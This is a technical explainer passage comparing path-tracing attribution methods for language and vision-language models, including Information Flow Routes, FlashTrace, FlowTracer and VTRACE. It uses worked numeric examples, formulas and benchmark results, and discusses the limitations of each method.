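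The other remedy is to score the whole answer. The answer's log-probability includes that of the first "dog", so the dog's patches get credit. But the map then also shows the evidence for the umbrella, which a reader who asked about "wet" can't separate from the evidence for that word.

A compromise is to score "wet" together with the earlier words it depends on. Adding the first "dog" gives a total ratio of 2.83 + 2.48 = 5.31. But the researcher has to guess which words to include, and the sum gives each one full weight even if "wet" depends on it only slightly. Path-tracing methods try to derive the weights from the model.

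### Direct routes

These methods treat the tokens as points in a graph. An arrow runs from each token to every later token influenced by it, with a number for how much it contributed. Suppose a patch of wet fur contributes 0.8 to the first "dog" and 0.05 to "wet", and the first "dog" contributes 0.9 to "wet". A method that counts only direct arrows gives almost all the credit for "wet" to the word "dog" and only 0.05 to the patch.

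Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph for one prediction in a text-only model. They start from the final vector at the position that makes the prediction. It is a sum of parts, which come from the layer below, the feed-forward network and each earlier token that an attention head read. The method keeps the parts whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves down to their sources and repeats the procedure. With `|v|` for the sum of a vector's absolute entries, the importance of a part `z` in a sum `y` is

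```
proximity(z, y)  = max( 0, |y| - |y - z| )
importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / sum of the proximities of all parts
```

Suppose the parts (4, 1), (1, 1) and (-1, 0) add up to (4, 2). Their proximities to the sum are 5, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The third part reduced the sum's first coordinate, but the method gives it a score of zero instead of a negative one.

The method needs only one run of the model. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it recovered attention heads that other researchers had found by activation patching. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

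According to *Tracing the Evidence*, the scores cover only direct contributions from the input to the answer. If applied to "wet", they would mostly point to the first "dog".

### FlashTrace goes one step further back

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this problem in text models that reason at length. They asked Qwen3 8B to find several facts scattered through a long text, then attributed its answers with AttnLRP, which passes a score backward through the network. As the reasoning got longer, the share of credit that went to the reasoning itself rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of the key input tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

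Their method, FlashTrace, published in February 2026, makes a second pass. The first pass attributes the answer to everything before it. The second takes the reasoning tokens as its target, weighted by the credit they received in the first, and attributes them in turn. The final credit of the input is

```
input credit = credit in pass 1 + (share left on the reasoning in pass 1) × credit in pass 2 + ...
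```

In a description, the earlier answer words take the role of the reasoning. If the first pass gives 10% of the credit for "wet" to the input and 90% to earlier answer words, and the second pass moves 40% of those words' credit to the input, the input gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. The other 0.54 stays with the words. A third pass with the same split would move another 0.22 to the input, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra pass in all their experiments.

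FlashTrace covers a whole span in each pass. An attention head's contribution from a source token is a vector that depends only on the source, multiplied by an attention weight. FlashTrace sums the weights over the span first, so it computes each vector only once, however long the span is. It took under 20 seconds on a target of 5,000 tokens, compared with over 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes.

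The extra pass helped most when the model had to follow chains of variable assignments. FlashTrace ranked between 51% and 76% of the key tokens in the top tenth, and no other method exceeded 26%. On multi-step reasoning questions, Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a full trace through every token. The full trace was somewhat better on deletion (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. They caution that their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not its direct causal effect.

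### FlowTracer conserves the flow

In *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (June 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues present FlowTracer, which follows every path instead of a fixed number of steps. They designed it to reward the right tokens when training text models. The number on each arrow is the attention weight, averaged over heads and middle layers.

Many arrows lead to words that have no influence on the answer. FlowTracer therefore computes each token's reach, the total strength of all its paths to the answer, and reweights the arrows:

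```
reach(answer) = 1
reach(i)      = sum over later tokens k of W(i→k) × reach(k)
W'(i→k)       = W(i→k) × reach(k) / reach(i)
```

In the example, "wet" is the answer and has a reach of 1. The first "dog" has a reach of 0.9, and the patch has a reach of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.77. After reweighting, 93.5% of the patch's flow goes through "dog" and 6.5% goes straight to "wet". The weights on the arrows leaving each token now add up to 1, so no flow is lost.

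Dong and colleagues tested the result on school mathematics problems by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and having the model rewrite the rest. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the highest flow, 29.5% when they chose tokens at random and 14.9% when they blocked those with the lowest flow. Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols. If image descriptions behave similarly, some of the visual information that influences a late word may reach it through earlier punctuation.

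FlowTracer is less suited to ranking the patches. It starts every prompt token with the same amount of flow, all of which has to reach the answer, so a patch of sky with a reach of 0.01 would start with as much flow as the patch of fur with a reach of 0.77. The method also needs a clearly marked answer, such as the final result of a calculation. Dong and colleagues say they have yet to handle open-ended text, so someone explaining a description has to pick the target word or phrase first.

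### VTRACE adds up every path

*Tracing the Evidence*, from September 2026, presents VTRACE, which extends path tracing to models that take images. It works in three stages.

#### A score for every pair of tokens

VTRACE measures how much each earlier token `i` contributed to each later token `j`. At every layer, attention adds a vector to the hidden state of `j`, called `update(j)` below. Each head `h` forms this vector from what it reads at the earlier tokens, `f_h(i)`, multiplied by its attention weights:

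```
g_h(i) = f_h(i) - average of f_h over all input tokens of the same kind (image or text)

W(i→j) = average over layers of
         max( 0, sum over heads h of attention_h(j, i) × ( g_h(i) · update(j) ) )
         / length of update(j)
```

Subtracting the average removes what all patches have in common. Suppose a head reads (5, 0), (5, 2) and (5, 1) from three patches and the update is (10, 3). The dot products are 50, 56 and 53, so the patches look almost equally important. After VTRACE subtracts the average vector, (5, 1), the dot products are -3, 3 and 0, and only the second patch gets any credit.

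The same step also reduces the credit given to evidence that fills the picture. In a photograph of nothing but a red wall, the redness would be part of the average, so the patches would get little credit for the word "red".

#### The sum over all paths

The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. If the scores stand in a matrix `W`, with a row for each source and a column for each receiver, then `W²` holds the total strength of all two-arrow paths between each pair of tokens, `W³` that of all three-arrow paths, and so on. VTRACE adds them all up:

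```
R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + ... = (I - γW)⁻¹ - I
```

Here `I` is the identity matrix, and `γ` sets how much weight longer paths get. The arrows only run forward in the text, so no path can have more arrows than there are tokens. The sum therefore has finitely many terms, so a single matrix inversion gives the exact total.

For the patch, the first "dog" and "wet", in that order, with `γ = 1`:

```
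      | 0   0.8   0.05 |            | 0   0.8   0.77 |
W  =  | 0   0     0.9  |      R  =  | 0   0     0.9  |
      | 0   0     0    |            | 0   0     0    |
```

The patch's direct credit for "wet" is 0.05. Its total credit is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77, which equals its reach in FlowTracer. The real method first divides `W` by its largest entry, a step this example omits.

VTRACE then gives each token one score for the chosen target:

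```
score(r) = ( 1 + total credit reaching r from earlier tokens ) × ( total credit from r to the target )
```

The patch's score is (1 + 0) × 0.77 = 0.77, and the first "dog" has a score of (1 + 0.8) × 0.9 = 1.62. The final ranking includes only the image and the prompt, but the scores of the intermediate words are also available.

#### Balancing image against text

Even after this, the scores of text tokens tend to be much larger than those of patches. VTRACE corrects the balance by replacing the image, the prompt text or both with padding and measuring how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. It then divides the joint effect with Shapley values, which here average what the image adds on its own with what it adds when the text is already there:

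```
image part = ½ × ( fall without image + fall without both - fall without text )
text part  = ½ × ( fall without text  + fall without both - fall without image )
```

If the log-probability falls by 30 without the image, 10 without the text and 50 without both, the image's part of the 50 is 35 and the text's part is 15, so the image should get 70% of the credit. If the scores of the image patches add up to 2 and those of the prompt words to 18, VTRACE multiplies every patch's score by 21, which gives the patches 42 out of a new total of 60.

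This step applies the same factor to all patches, so it doesn't change the map of the image and matters only when patches and words are ranked together. The published procedure also measures the drops on the whole response, even when the target is one word. A late word that depends little on the image would therefore get the image share of the whole response.

### How well it did

The developers tested VTRACE on six benchmarks of visual reasoning: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. For each question, Qwen3-VL 8B wrote one response with its reasoning, and every method ranked the input tokens by their importance for that whole response. In the image test, the testers blurred or restored only patches. In the joint test, they also removed or restored the words of the question. These are averages of the published scores over the six benchmarks:

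| Method | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE had the best scores on all six benchmarks. On other models it usually scored best, but not always. For example, with InternVL3.5 8B on VisualPuzzles, a simple method that multiplies attention through the layers scored 0.622 on image insertion, while VTRACE scored 0.617.

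The scoring rule never lets the insertion curve fall or the deletion curve rise. If restoring one patch raises the response's likelihood and restoring the next lowers it, the insertion curve stays at the higher value. Even a random order should therefore score somewhat higher on insertion than on deletion, so a small gap between the two scores doesn't show that the map is useful.

An ablation shows where the gains came from:

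| Version | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without multi-step paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Summing the paths matters most. Without it, the pairwise scores do about as well on the image as Information Flow Routes did in the main test, and they do much worse than any method in the first table when words and patches compete.

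In one example, a picture of an officer, the officer's cap is evidence for the response, and its influence passes through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among the picture's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct credit, 51st along the single strongest path and 2nd when VTRACE added up all paths. The developers chose this case to illustrate the method, and the ranks don't establish that the model relied on the cap.

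They checked four other pictures more directly by blurring one patch at a time and recording how far the likelihood of the response fell. VTRACE's top patches accounted for more of this drop than any rival's on two of the pictures, and it tied with FlowTracer on the third. On the fourth, which showed a snooker table, VTRACE came behind AttnLRP and also highlighted the player and the edge of the table.

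VTRACE is also fast. It builds its matrix once, so attributing every generated token took a median of 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for a single span. Mapping every word of a long description would take little longer than mapping one.

### Do early tokens get too much credit?

A token near the start of the text has more paths to a late word than one just before it. If every arrow in the graph had the same strength `w`, the total credit of a token `d` positions before the target would be

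```
w × (1 + w)^(d - 1)
```

With `w = 0.01`, the token just before the target gets 0.01 credit and one 500 positions back gets 1.43, or 143 times as much, although its direct arrow is no stronger. So the sum favours early tokens, including the image's, which come before all the answer's words.

The first factor in VTRACE's token score corrects for this. Later tokens receive more credit from earlier ones, and when all arrows are equal, the two effects cancel exactly and every token gets the same score. With real arrows, they can cancel only approximately. The factor also gives tokens credit for what passed through them. The language model processes patches in order, so a patch of pavement that attended to the dog's patches can get credit for the dog.

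Some of the published evidence can't distinguish the image's real influence from the advantage of coming first. The share of the answer's credit that fell on the image rose from 0.7% with direct arrows to 1.6% with paths of up to two arrows, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths, but some rise would occur in any graph where the image comes first. The image test is better evidence because it compares patches only with one another, so an advantage they all share can't change their order. In that test, adding the paths raised the insertion score from 0.578 to 0.631.

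The balance between direct and indirect credit also depends on the largest entry in `W`, even if that entry belongs to an unrelated pair of tokens. In the three-token example, the path through "dog" gets 14.4 times as much credit as the direct arrow. If an unrelated pair had a score of 1.8, dividing by it would shrink each arrow to 56% of its strength and the two-arrow path to 31%, so the path would get only 8 times as much credit as the direct arrow. The discount `γ` also affects this balance. VTRACE did best at `γ` = 1, but the same path sum applied to Information Flow Routes did best at about 0.5.

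Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, avoid much of this with a different rule, which requires each row of their graph to sum to 1. The graph, built for text models, also adds up credit along paths. But if a row holds everything that contributed to one piece of text, the total credit for that piece is fixed, and extra paths can't increase it. They report average gains of up to 40% in faithfulness over methods that relate the answer directly to the prompt. Nobody seems to have compared the two rules on images.

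### What the graph leaves out

VTRACE sets negative scores to zero before it adds up the paths. Suppose the patch's direct contribution to "wet" were -0.3 instead of 0.05, because something in it suggests a dry dog. If negative scores were kept, the patch's total would be 0.72 - 0.3 = 0.42, but VTRACE gives it 0.72. A patch with only negative contributions gets a score of zero, even though it may be the one that nearly changed the word.

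The zeros also hide evidence that works by ruling something out. A patch may lower the chance of "cat" early in the text, which makes "dog" more likely later. Two negative arrows in a row would make a positive path, but clipping removes both.

The pairwise scores also can't be used to answer contrastive questions, such as why the model wrote "red" rather than "blue". They measure agreement with everything that attention added at a position, and their formula has no term for the word the model then wrote. The scores leave out the feed-forward networks too, which transform what attention brings in and can change which word the model writes.

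**The graph has no arrow for the choice of a word.** The arrow from the patch to "dog" measures the visual content that attention adds to that token's vector when the model reads "dog". But the model chose "dog" one step earlier, while processing "brown". The paths follow content that the stored vectors carry forward, so they don't measure how the picture led the model to write "dog" and thereby made a second "dog" likely. Both influences will often come from the same patches, since a model that has just written "dog" probably attends to the dog again.

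### The dispute over deletion tests

Li and colleagues reject deletion and insertion tests for assistants because changing the image leads the model to write different text. The VTRACE tests blur the ranked patches in up to 20 steps, but they avoid this problem by using teacher forcing to score the original response at each step.

Because the text is fixed, the test measures only the fixed-text effect, not the direct or total effect, and it adds that effect up over the whole response. The response includes first mentions, so the patches behind them get credit even without tracing. In the three-token example, the direct arrows alone give the patch 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 for "dog" and "wet" together. A good score for the whole response is therefore weak evidence that the patch should get 0.77 rather than 0.05 for "wet" alone.

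Scoring one late word with the text fixed would be a sharper test, but it suits some words better than others. In the earlier invented example, most of the image's influence on "wet" came through stored vectors, so a map that follows them should score higher than a map of direct credit. For the second "dog", a map that highlighted the dog in the photograph would score poorly, even though that dog is why the word is there.

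Only the total effect would justify such a map. To measure it, a tester could blur the top-ranked patches, let the model write several new descriptions and count how many still mention the dog a second time. With 20 blurring steps and 20 descriptions per step, testing one map would require 400 descriptions, plus a way of deciding whether different wordings make the same claim. Li and colleagues' concern about changing text and computing time does apply here.

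Another gap is that all six benchmarks ask questions that need reasoning, and the instructions told the model to reason step by step and end with a final answer. Later steps in such a response often use facts stated in earlier ones, which favours tracing paths. A description keeps introducing new objects, so summing paths could help less there, and mainly with repeated mentions and details that follow from earlier ones.

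False details in a description would be a harder test. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 correctly writes "cars" because of the photograph, then falsely writes "people" because of "cars". If both influences are strong, a path map for "people" will highlight the cars, and a user who sees only the map may conclude that the model mistook a car for a person. The score of the intermediate word "cars" would help correct that reading by showing that the picture influenced "people" through an accurate word.
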